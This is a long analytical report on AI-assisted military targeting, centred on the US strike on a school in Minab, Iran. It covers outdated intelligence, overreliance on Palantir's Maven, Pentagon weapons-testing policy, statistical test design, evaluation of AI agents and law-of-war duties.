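The comparison, which Probasco published in August 2024, comes from exercises. The older team was a "time-critical" targeting cell, which deals with targets that may soon move or disappear. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the aim was for Maven and its users to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 people would have a combined 72 seconds of staff time for each decision, while 2,000 people would have two hours. The 72 seconds is not the time anyone spends judging a target, because software does part of the work and many tactical decisions are not strikes, but it does show how little human attention the goal allows for.

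The comparison also concerns a different kind of work from the planning behind the Minab strike. A time-critical cell needs to know where a launcher is now. The building in Minab had not moved, so staff needed to know whether its use had changed since it was first listed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American forces had hit 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days of the war.

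| Period | US targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First 12 days | 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The daily average over the whole period was about a third of the opening day's total, probably in part because staff had prepared many of the opening targets before the war. The White House said all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, although military investigators had already concluded in March that American forces had hit the school by mistake.

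### From naval compound to school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the base.

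The school appeared in public sources. A Washington Post reporter quoted by Gizmodo pointed out that its murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that this tool was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

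The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, its age cannot fully explain the strike on the school, because an image from 2019 should have shown the fence, the entrances and the sports field. The people who used the image may have overlooked these features, or may have used it only to locate a building whose purpose they thought they knew.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, sent US Central Command data on the building with a code marking it as military, the Times reports, and officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify them with newer imagery or data from another agency. Reviewers also check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. Staff can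 also test the underlying intelligence in an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

### The morning of the strike

28 February was a school day. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am, and staff at the school in Minab called parents and asked them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father took his ten-year-old son away about ten minutes before hearing the explosions.

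Airwars (2026) collected the survivors' accounts. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher, was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11.16 when the first missile hit the school steps. She remembered the second hitting the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion and that the second missile hit that room, which suggests a longer gap than Zakeri remembered.

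The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A spokesman for Iran's education ministry instead counted three attacks. The Associated Press could not verify the number but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound, so the school was one of several aim points.

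The death toll also varies by source. Iranian state media first gave 168 as the total number of dead. Some later reports, such as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), give 168 as the number of children and count 14 teachers separately.

| Origin of the figure | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | At least 175 | Most | The New York Times |
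| State media, as quoted in July | 182 | 168 | The New Arab |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils | Airwars |
| Airwars, from names | At least 157 | 123 | Airwars |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |

The lower figures are more reliable. The prosecutor replaced the earlier figure of 168 with 156 after an investigation that included DNA tests, and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate the toll. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name and allows for as many as 168 deaths. The UN mission's figures match those of Airwars exactly, so the two counts may not be independent.

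### Human error, bypassed warnings and overreliance on Maven

The first official explanations played down the role of AI. On 11 March, American officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame for the error, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. They described the error as a human mistake of a kind common in war. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists.

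These were early judgements. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported on 11 March that the formal investigation was only beginning and that investigators still had to interview the planners and commanders.

In July CNN gave a different account of the human error, according to The New Arab. Three sources said that the platform staff use to develop targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that senior officials bypassed these warnings for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike. If so, the officials had reason to know before the strike that the information might be out of date.

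In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, cuts to the staff who review risks to civilians, and overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, the site was among the targets Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds that some of the staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The headline of this partisan newsletter goes further than Bloomberg's findings, which list people's overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

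Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed.

The reply is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned, since no published account suggests that the software changed a correct label into a wrong one. It is a weaker defence against the charge of overreliance. If Palantir did not think it was Maven's job to find bad intelligence, and some users thought it was, each side could leave the checking to the other. The functions Palantir has since added suggest that checks were missing and that software could do at least some of them.

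The accounts from March and September can both be true. In March, officials said the wrong label came from an old record that people had failed to correct. Bloomberg's sources in September gave overreliance on software as a reason nobody caught the error before the strike.

CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's, because CNN reported that the platform produced warnings, while Bloomberg reported that Maven failed to flag the problem. If the platform was Maven, it may have shown general warnings about old records but missed the specific contradictions in this one. The platform may also have been a separate system, whose warnings Maven's users never saw. The remedy depends on whether users saw a warning. Bypassing a correct warning means trusting the machine too little or being in too much of a hurry, while feeling safe because no warning has appeared is automation bias.

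Nearly all these sources are anonymous, and some have interests at stake. Blaming either Maven or intelligence staff can help the commanders who approved the strike, and blaming the staff can also help Palantir. Bloomberg's sources probably had more information than the officials who spoke in March, because investigators had finished their interviews and submitted findings in the meantime.

The strike has a precedent from before such software existed. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". The Minab strike could therefore plausibly have happened without AI. The Belgrade bombing also shows that staff can rely too much on another agency,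 just as some, by Bloomberg's account, relied too much on Maven.

### What the Pentagon has not published

The independent investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). An official later told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

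In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections in November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not given a release date. As of early July, it had not ordered the wider intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

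Without the findings, several questions about the role of AI remain open:

- What did Maven display about the building, including the date of the record?
- Which platform contained the warnings, and who decided to bypass them?
- Did anyone request the optional vetting or a computer comparison of old and new images?
- How many other targets on the list rested on records as old as this one?

The number of outdated records matters most for judging the speed claims. One among 13,000 would be a terrible but rare failure. If there were hundreds, the strike in Minab would be the best-documented result of a general weakness. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab record was probably not the only outdated one.

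### How many people it takes to check 1,000 targets

The number of people needed to check a target list depends on how long each check takes and how soon the staff must finish:

people at work at any moment = (targets × hours per target) / hours available

Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. To finish in 24 hours, about 21 reviewers must be working at any moment, which takes 63 people in eight-hour shifts. The table gives the number working at any moment for other cases.

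| Time available for 1,000 targets | 2 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.4 people | 21 people | 125 people |
| 48 hours | 0.7 | 10 | 63 |
| 30 days | Less than 0.1 | 0.7 | 4 |

A cell of 20 people therefore could not quite have spent half an hour on each target in a day, even if they did nothing else for all 24 hours. But the two intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands, according to the Times. With their help, the military could probably have spent half an hour checking every target, even at the pace of the first day.

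Most of the checking could have been done before the war, at a slower pace. The base in Minab was a deliberate target, meaning one chosen in advance, and Albergotti's sources thought it had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades. Staff can check such targets in the months before a war and then look only for recent changes. If each check takes half an hour, one person working full-time could review 1,000 targets in about three months. Checking all 13,000 would take 6,500 hours, or roughly a year for four people.

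The task was larger than this suggests, because planners had far more potential targets than they eventually struck. They reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, so staff had less time to finalise the list than in earlier wars, and analysts did not manage to update everything. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles. But staff who cannot check every record can start with the oldest, and the warnings CNN described should have helped them find those records.

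Reviewers also needed something besides the database entry to check against, such as a current image, the 2019 note or an internet search. Any of these could have alerted them to a problem in minutes.

### How accuracy and speed carry an old error forward

A cruise missile flies to the coordinates that its planners give it, so a high hit rate makes an outdated record more dangerous. For a list of targets:

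wrong buildings hit = targets × share with outdated records × share of those that checks miss × hit rate

Suppose that 1 per cent of 1,000 records are outdated and that checks catch half of them, leaving five wrong targets. Weapons with a hit rate of 50 per cent would hit two or three of them, while weapons with a hit rate of 95 per cent would hit nearly all five. These figures exclude bombs that miss a valid target and land on something else. More accurate weapons protect civilians by reducing such misses.

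That protection could have been substantial in Minab. The blogger benvanroo notes in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* that about half the bombs that American B-17s dropped from high altitude in 1943 landed more than 1,200 feet from the aim point. With such weapons, an attack on the naval base would have endangered a school less than 300 feet away even if every record had been right. Modern missiles can hit a base and leave a neighbouring building standing, but only if the planners know which building is which, so the outcome depends more on the records as weapons become more accurate.

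Fast software can leave people less time to correct an outdated or inaccurate record, although it does not make the record itself any worse. According to Bloomberg, Maven cut the work of compiling and vetting proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some of that time had presumably been spent copying data between systems, and saving it does no harm. But a person who spends an hour assembling a file by hand may notice that the only photograph is seven years old. If software assembles the file, someone has to be assigned to check for such problems.

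Striking faster also leaves less time to learn from a mistake. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, that the first strike hits one of them, and that commanders need two days to discover the error and recheck the remaining targets. At 50 strikes a day, they would hit about 100 more targets in that time, of which on average about one would be wrong. At 1,000 a day, they would hit all ten wrong targets before the review was half finished. In Iran, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike in Minab. American forces had struck about 1,000 targets by the end of the first day.

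Speed may have had military value against aircraft and launchers that Iran could move, but the naval compound would still have been there the next day.

### Whether automated comparison could have prevented it

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare far more images and documents than people can. Benvanroo describes a possible check in which a program would find that the database entry was years old, compare it with recent satellite images, local news and lists of schools, and send the target back to a person if these did not match. He argues that the AI already in use did not catch the error because nobody had given it this task.

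The Minab case is good evidence for a check of this kind. The outward signs were clear, several public sources mentioned the school, and computer-vision software that compares satellite images already existed. But according to Albergotti, reviewers would normally have used it only after noticing an anomaly themselves. Reviewers without a recent image had little reason to request the one test that could have shown them what had changed.

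Running the comparison on every target first would make better use of the software and the reviewers. Suppose ten of 1,000 buildings have changed from military to civilian use, and the software flags nine of them along with 99 of the 990 that have not. Only 8 per cent of the flags would be right. That many false alarms would be disastrous in an air defence system that fires automatically, but here each one takes a reviewer half an hour to check. Checking the 108 flagged buildings would take 54 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. Reviewers would still miss the tenth building unless they also checked some of those the software had cleared.

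If the software had compared a current image with the seven-year-old one, it might have found little change, because the building was already a school in 2019. It would have needed an image from before the conversion, or the ability to recognise a school directly. Many other cases are harder than Minab. A block of flats that becomes a clinic or a shelter may look the same from above, and an enemy could paint a playground on a military site once it knew the software checked for playgrounds.

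The comparison with self-driving cars, which Albergotti and benvanroo both make, is weaker. Benvanroo cites a study of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove, which found that they had 85 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers had. He acknowledges that no comparable data exist for targeting. A car company can also count its crashes, whereas an air force may never learn that a building it destroyed was civilian.

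The strongest reason for caution is that an analyst did catch the change, identifying the school in 2019 without an automated comparison, but the finding never reached the target database. A program that recorded the finding in the same unconnected tool would have made no difference. If CNN's sources are right, staff also had warnings that their intelligence was old and went ahead anyway. An alert that showed a picture of the playground beside the word "military" would have been much harder to bypass than another reminder to verify old data.

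## How accuracy and speed claims can be tested before use

Tests can reveal a weak system before it harms anyone. The US Air Force changed the sensor in tests of its experimental targeting program and discovered, before anyone used the program in combat, that it was overconfident. But a test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. Exercises had exposed Patriot's friendly-fire problem years before 2003, yet the Army still sent the system to Iraq with automatic engagement as the default.

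### Who tests American weapons

The US Army, Navy and Air Force test the weapons they buy. Developmental tests check whether a weapon meets its design requirements, and operational tests check whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. A service usually wants its own programme to pass, so a separate Pentagon office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the operational test plans for major programmes and judges the results. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

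The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the main rules on autonomy. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The services must test both kinds realistically, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The services must also show that they can reprogram a weapon's AI quickly, and they must test later software changes.

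Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. This review exempts semi-autonomous weapons, including drones whose software only steers them to a target that a pilot chose. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Patriot and Aegis. All of these weapons still need testing. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules.

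Tests are supposed to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work, but the directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. It leaves such details to officials, including the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who must issue guidance on testing AI in weapons. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, although a wrong recommendation can be as deadly as a wrong choice by an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that it is unclear where AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, would fit.

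The 2023 text appears to still be in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). That deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public.

Five days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law that would make the directive's review a legal requirement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require systems to record how they selected targets, and would set up a central collection of failures and near misses. In 2003, the Army had a report of false Patriot tracks in Jordan, but it never reached the units in Kuwait. A shared collection could help such reports reach other units.

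### Fewer testers and faster adoption

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

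Sources count the earlier staff differently. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians, while the lawmakers' letter gives 126 authorised posts. An appendix to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows the testing office's civilian posts falling from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rising to 45 by January 2026. Meanwhile, the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. On GAO's figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from three to nearly six, then fell to just under four if the number of programmes has not changed since.

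Staff told GAO that they now oversaw more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They lost access to test data for about two months. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its warning describes a risk, not a number of faulty weapons, and relies heavily on people with an interest in a larger office. Still, people are more likely to miss faults when they assess an unfamiliar kind of weapon.

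Some programmes may avoid the office altogether. The services can buy prototypes through a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which is outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such projects. The directive's testing rules apply to every route, but without the office's oversight a service may be the main judge of its own tests. Outsiders can also check less, because the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. The Senate draft would give the office more work on AI, while the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

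The Pentagon was also trying to adopt AI faster. Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless a law imposes it. Hegseth counted test and evaluation among the barriers he now considered "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

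The official reasons are that rivals are adopting military AI quickly and that bureaucracy has kept the best tools from American troops. Trump's memorandum adds that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. It also calls for rigorous evaluation, a test range for AI, and standard test methods within 120 days. But Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the new board could apparently waive its testing rules. The Senate draft would stop the board from waiving at least some of them.

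### A test that could support or refute the claims

Suppose a supplier claims that its software helps crews find mobile missile launchers more accurately and in a fifth of the time. Before any trial, the army should write down the conditions in which it will use the software, including the terrain, season, sensors, number of ordinary trucks and the crews' workload. It should also decide which results would count as failure, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure afterwards. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that developers, testers and operators start discussing measures early and keep revising them, because a good technical score may not mean good performance in an operation.

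In this invented test, the scenes contain 100 enemy launchers, 20 launchers captured by friendly forces and 880 civilian trucks. The testers placed every object, so they have the reliable answers that Lavender's checkers lacked. Trained crews work under three conditions: with their usual tools, with the software at the advertised speed, and with the software but as much time as they had with their usual tools. They see different but equally hard scenes in each condition, and the order of the conditions varies between crews, so that practice does not favour the software as it may have in the Air Force's DASH experiments.

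| | Usual tools, 25 minutes | Software, 5 minutes | Software, 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy launchers approved for attack | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| Captured launchers approved | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Civilian trucks approved | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Detection rate (enemy launchers found) | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Predictive value (approved objects that were launchers) | 94% | 91% | 97% |
| Target validity (approved objects that were rightful targets) | 91% | 77% | 93% |

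The supplier could truthfully report that crews found 25 more enemy launchers in a fifth of the time, and that more than 90 per cent of the objects they approved were launchers. But hurried crews approved 25 wrongful attacks instead of six. Most were on captured launchers, which the software had labelled correctly. Haste appears to have caused the problem, since the same software improved every measure when crews kept their 25 minutes (last column). A test without that column could lead the army to reject useful software, or to buy it and use it badly.

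These predictive values depend on how common launchers are in the test. If launchers will be much rarer in the field, testers should recalculate the values with the expected numbers, using the same formula as for Patriot's false alarms. They should also score the software alone to work out what share of its errors the crews catch.

Speed tests should measure the time from first detection to decision, including any time people spend preparing data for the software. If a crew receives a recommendation in ten seconds and then spends four minutes finding a recent photograph, the decision has taken more than four minutes. Recording judgement time separately shows whether crews spend less time on judgement when they use the software.

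A separate team should then try to mislead the crews and the software with camouflage, decoys and jamming. It could also plant an outdated record like the one for the Minab school and see whether anyone notices. Developers should not know these tricks in advance, or they will tailor the software to them.

Testers need to repeat much of this testing after each update, because retraining a model on snowy scenes may make it worse in deserts. They can run every new version automatically on a set of recorded scenes, then hold trials with crews after larger changes. They should keep the scenes secret from developers, who could otherwise tune the software to them.

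### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a system makes an error in a share p of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them pass without an error is:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that a system's error rate is below p, testers need about 3 / p trials with no errors. A system with an error rate of p would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing that many trials without an error.

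| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

About 300 trials without an error are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system's error rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 error-free trials. If one error occurs, the test for 1 per cent needs 473 trials, and if two occur, it needs 628. A system can meet the 1 per cent limit and still fail the test, because one that errs in 0.5 per cent of cases has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error.

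Some weapons need much lower error rates. For example, Patriot needed a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 450,000 friendly flights for 99 in 100 of its alarms in Iraq to be real. Testers would need about 1.35 million flights without a false alarm to show that it met this rate, which is 33 times the number in the 30-day campaign. No air force would stage that many flights, but testers could replay radar data recorded from ordinary ones.

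The calculation holds only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions of use. Three hundred trials in a desert are no evidence about performance in snow, and 300 frames showing the same truck are closer to one trial than to 300. If testers divide 300 trials equally among six kinds of terrain and see no errors, they can be confident of an error rate below 1 per cent only for that mixture. For each terrain, 50 error-free trials rule out only rates above about 6 per cent.

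Simulation can supply many more cases, including rare or dangerous ones such as soldiers surrendering beside a tank. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, estimate that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions or test cases. But a simulation contains only what its builders put in, and the one in DASH could not fully include weather.

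Live trials can show whether a simulation is realistic. Suppose a weapon fails in 1 per cent of 10,000 simulated attacks, then in five of 50 live ones. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, five or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 50 live attacks. The testers should conclude that the simulation is missing something important, and running more simulated attacks would not fix that.

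### Why a successful demonstration is not enough

The Pentagon has long rated new technology on a scale of readiness levels from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has worked in operation). Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI system can reach level 7 because a prototype works in an operational environment, then fail on images unlike those in its training data.

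Mechanical parts usually fail in more predictable ways, so one demonstration can reveal more about the next use. The scale also leaves out the quality of the training data and whether operators know when to distrust the system. Browne and Bailey propose five further criteria:

- alignment, or whether the system does what commanders intend within their rules
- justified confidence, based on tests in varied conditions
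- governance, including who monitors the system and controls its updates
- data readiness, or whether the training and test data suit the mission
- human readiness, or whether users have the training and procedures they need

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on all five, so a high test score could not make up for untrained crews. The proposal leaves officials to decide the hardest question, what counts as aligned "enough", and Browne and Bailey concede that the answer is partly a value judgement. They say that whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. That distinction is less reassuring if people approve most of the recommendations.

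### Testing AI agents

An AI agent can decide which databases to search and which programs to use, and may pass work to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a set of such agents for targeting and managing battles (Department of War, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*). Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told CDO Magazine that the programme keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

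The Pentagon has promised to test Agent Network rigorously, but Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, doubt that existing methods can do this. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rest on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for AI agents.

| What testers usually assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
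|---|---|
| They can define the range of possible behaviour | It chooses its own steps towards a goal |
| They can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It may add tools or other agents while running |
| Its behaviour is repeatable | Small variations carry over from one step to the next |
| Test results stay up to date | It remembers earlier work, so it can change without an update |
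| Its objective stays the same | The objective may shift under operational pressure |
| Results for the parts hold for the whole | Agents can each give a valid answer that conflicts with the others |
| A person can supervise it | Agents work fast and pass tasks on, so the person has less time and understands less |

Suppose an agent relies on an outdated target list in one run out of 20 and consults recent images in the rest. Testers who run a scenario once have a 95 per cent chance of missing the problem. They would need to run it 59 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once, and reset the agent's memory between runs to keep the comparison fair.

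Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims. Testers could evaluate an agent for one kind of mission in one region, measure how much its answers vary and check each step as well as the final answer. A separate program could also enforce fixed limits, for example by blocking any recommendation that lacks an image from the past month. Some evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues recommend giving test results an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

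The paper reviews test methods and does not measure Agent Network's performance. The network may be accurate, but passing ordinary tests would be weak evidence that it is. Richard and colleagues also leave the assessment of human supervision to later research, although Stanley's assurance depends on that safeguard.

### Fielding first and learning in use

Delay can also kill people in wartime, since an army that spends six months testing a drone interceptor may lose soldiers whom an imperfect version would have saved. The enemy changes its tactics in the meantime, so the test conditions may be out of date by the end. Combat also provides more realistic data than any test range, as Maven's team found when it retrained models on Russian columns in Ukraine. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes an official spokesperson who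 refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

This case is strong for a weapon that fires at drones over empty desert. Its failures are easy to see, few bystanders are at risk, and waiting leaves troops exposed to attacks like the one that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Terminal guidance in Ukraine is similar in one respect, since crews can often tell within minutes whether a drone hit the target they chose.

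Errors about who or what the target was are much harder to learn from. A strike on a wrongly listed building looks like a success until someone investigates, and Lavender's developers could have received thousands of results without learning much about its errors. Armies that field a system before testing it need a way to discover mistakes at least as urgently as armies that test first.

Fielding a system before testing it does not remove the need for trials. If software wrongly approves 1 per cent of targets, its first 300 uses will include three wrongful attacks on average, and users may not record them as errors. Those harmed are often civilians who had no say in the decision to field it.

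Officials point to the war with Iran as proof that AI works in combat. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had shortened targeting timelines. Those are measures of output and speed, and the number of targets struck would include the Minab school. Maven had been in military use for years before the war, so urgency cannot explain why no recent error rates are public.

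Testing does not have to cause a long delay. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in short cycles and using digital models of weapons, partly because these practices help deliver equipment when troops need it. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

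An army under pressure could release software in stages, first for one area and one type of target, with a person checking every recommendation against independent evidence. It could test the software on thousands of recorded cases in the days before release and widen its use only if errors were few enough. This would give troops a useful tool early while limiting the harm from faults that the first tests missed. It would work only if someone outside the programme could stop the next stage, and the Pentagon now has fewer people in that position than in early 2025.

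## Legal duties, limits on use and review after strikes

A test measures how a system performs over many cases, but the law of war applies to each attack. Three duties in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bear most directly on claims about accuracy and speed:

- **Weapons review.** Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
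- **Verification.** Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military.
- **Proportionality.** They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, explains that lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the protocol. They regard proportionality the same way. It is less settled whether custom requires weapons reviews, but the Pentagon has required them as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

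### What a commander or lawyer needs to know

| Duty | Evidence about accuracy | Evidence about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Detection and false-alarm rates in the places and traffic where the force will use the weapon | How long the weapon can search after activation, and how long an operator has to stop it |
| Verification | The grounds for attacking this particular target, with the date and origin of each | How soon the target could move or attack, and how long another check would take |
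| Proportionality | The hit rate, the size of the blast and a tested estimate of how many civilians are nearby | How old that estimate will be when the weapon arrives |

A single accuracy percentage does not satisfy any of these duties. A weapon that reliably recognises tanks in an empty desert might pass a review for use there but fail one for use in a town. If developers retrain its software, the evidence used in the first review may no longer apply.

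Lawyers can disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A program that steers a missile is clearly part of a weapon, but a state could treat one that ranks targets as an office tool and never review it. The duty to verify still applies, because it falls on the people planning the attack, whatever software they use.

What is "feasible" depends on the time and resources available, so a crew facing an incoming missile has to check less than a staff planning to bomb a building next week. If AI can do days of work in seconds, as Admiral Cooper said, a staff that uses AI will therefore find it harder to argue that it had no time to look for a recent photograph.

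A proportionality assessment depends on how well planners have verified the target. Suppose they believe that a building is an empty barracks, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it is a school with 150 people inside, all of whom would be killed. The planners might expect no civilian deaths, but such attacks would kill an average of 1.5 civilians each. The law doesn't require this calculation, but an estimate that leaves out the chance of misidentification will be too low.

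*When Intelligence Fails* finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, because the building could not move and commercial satellite images showed that its use had changed. It treats the failure to verify as a separate violation from the attack on a civilian building. It also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the later ones.

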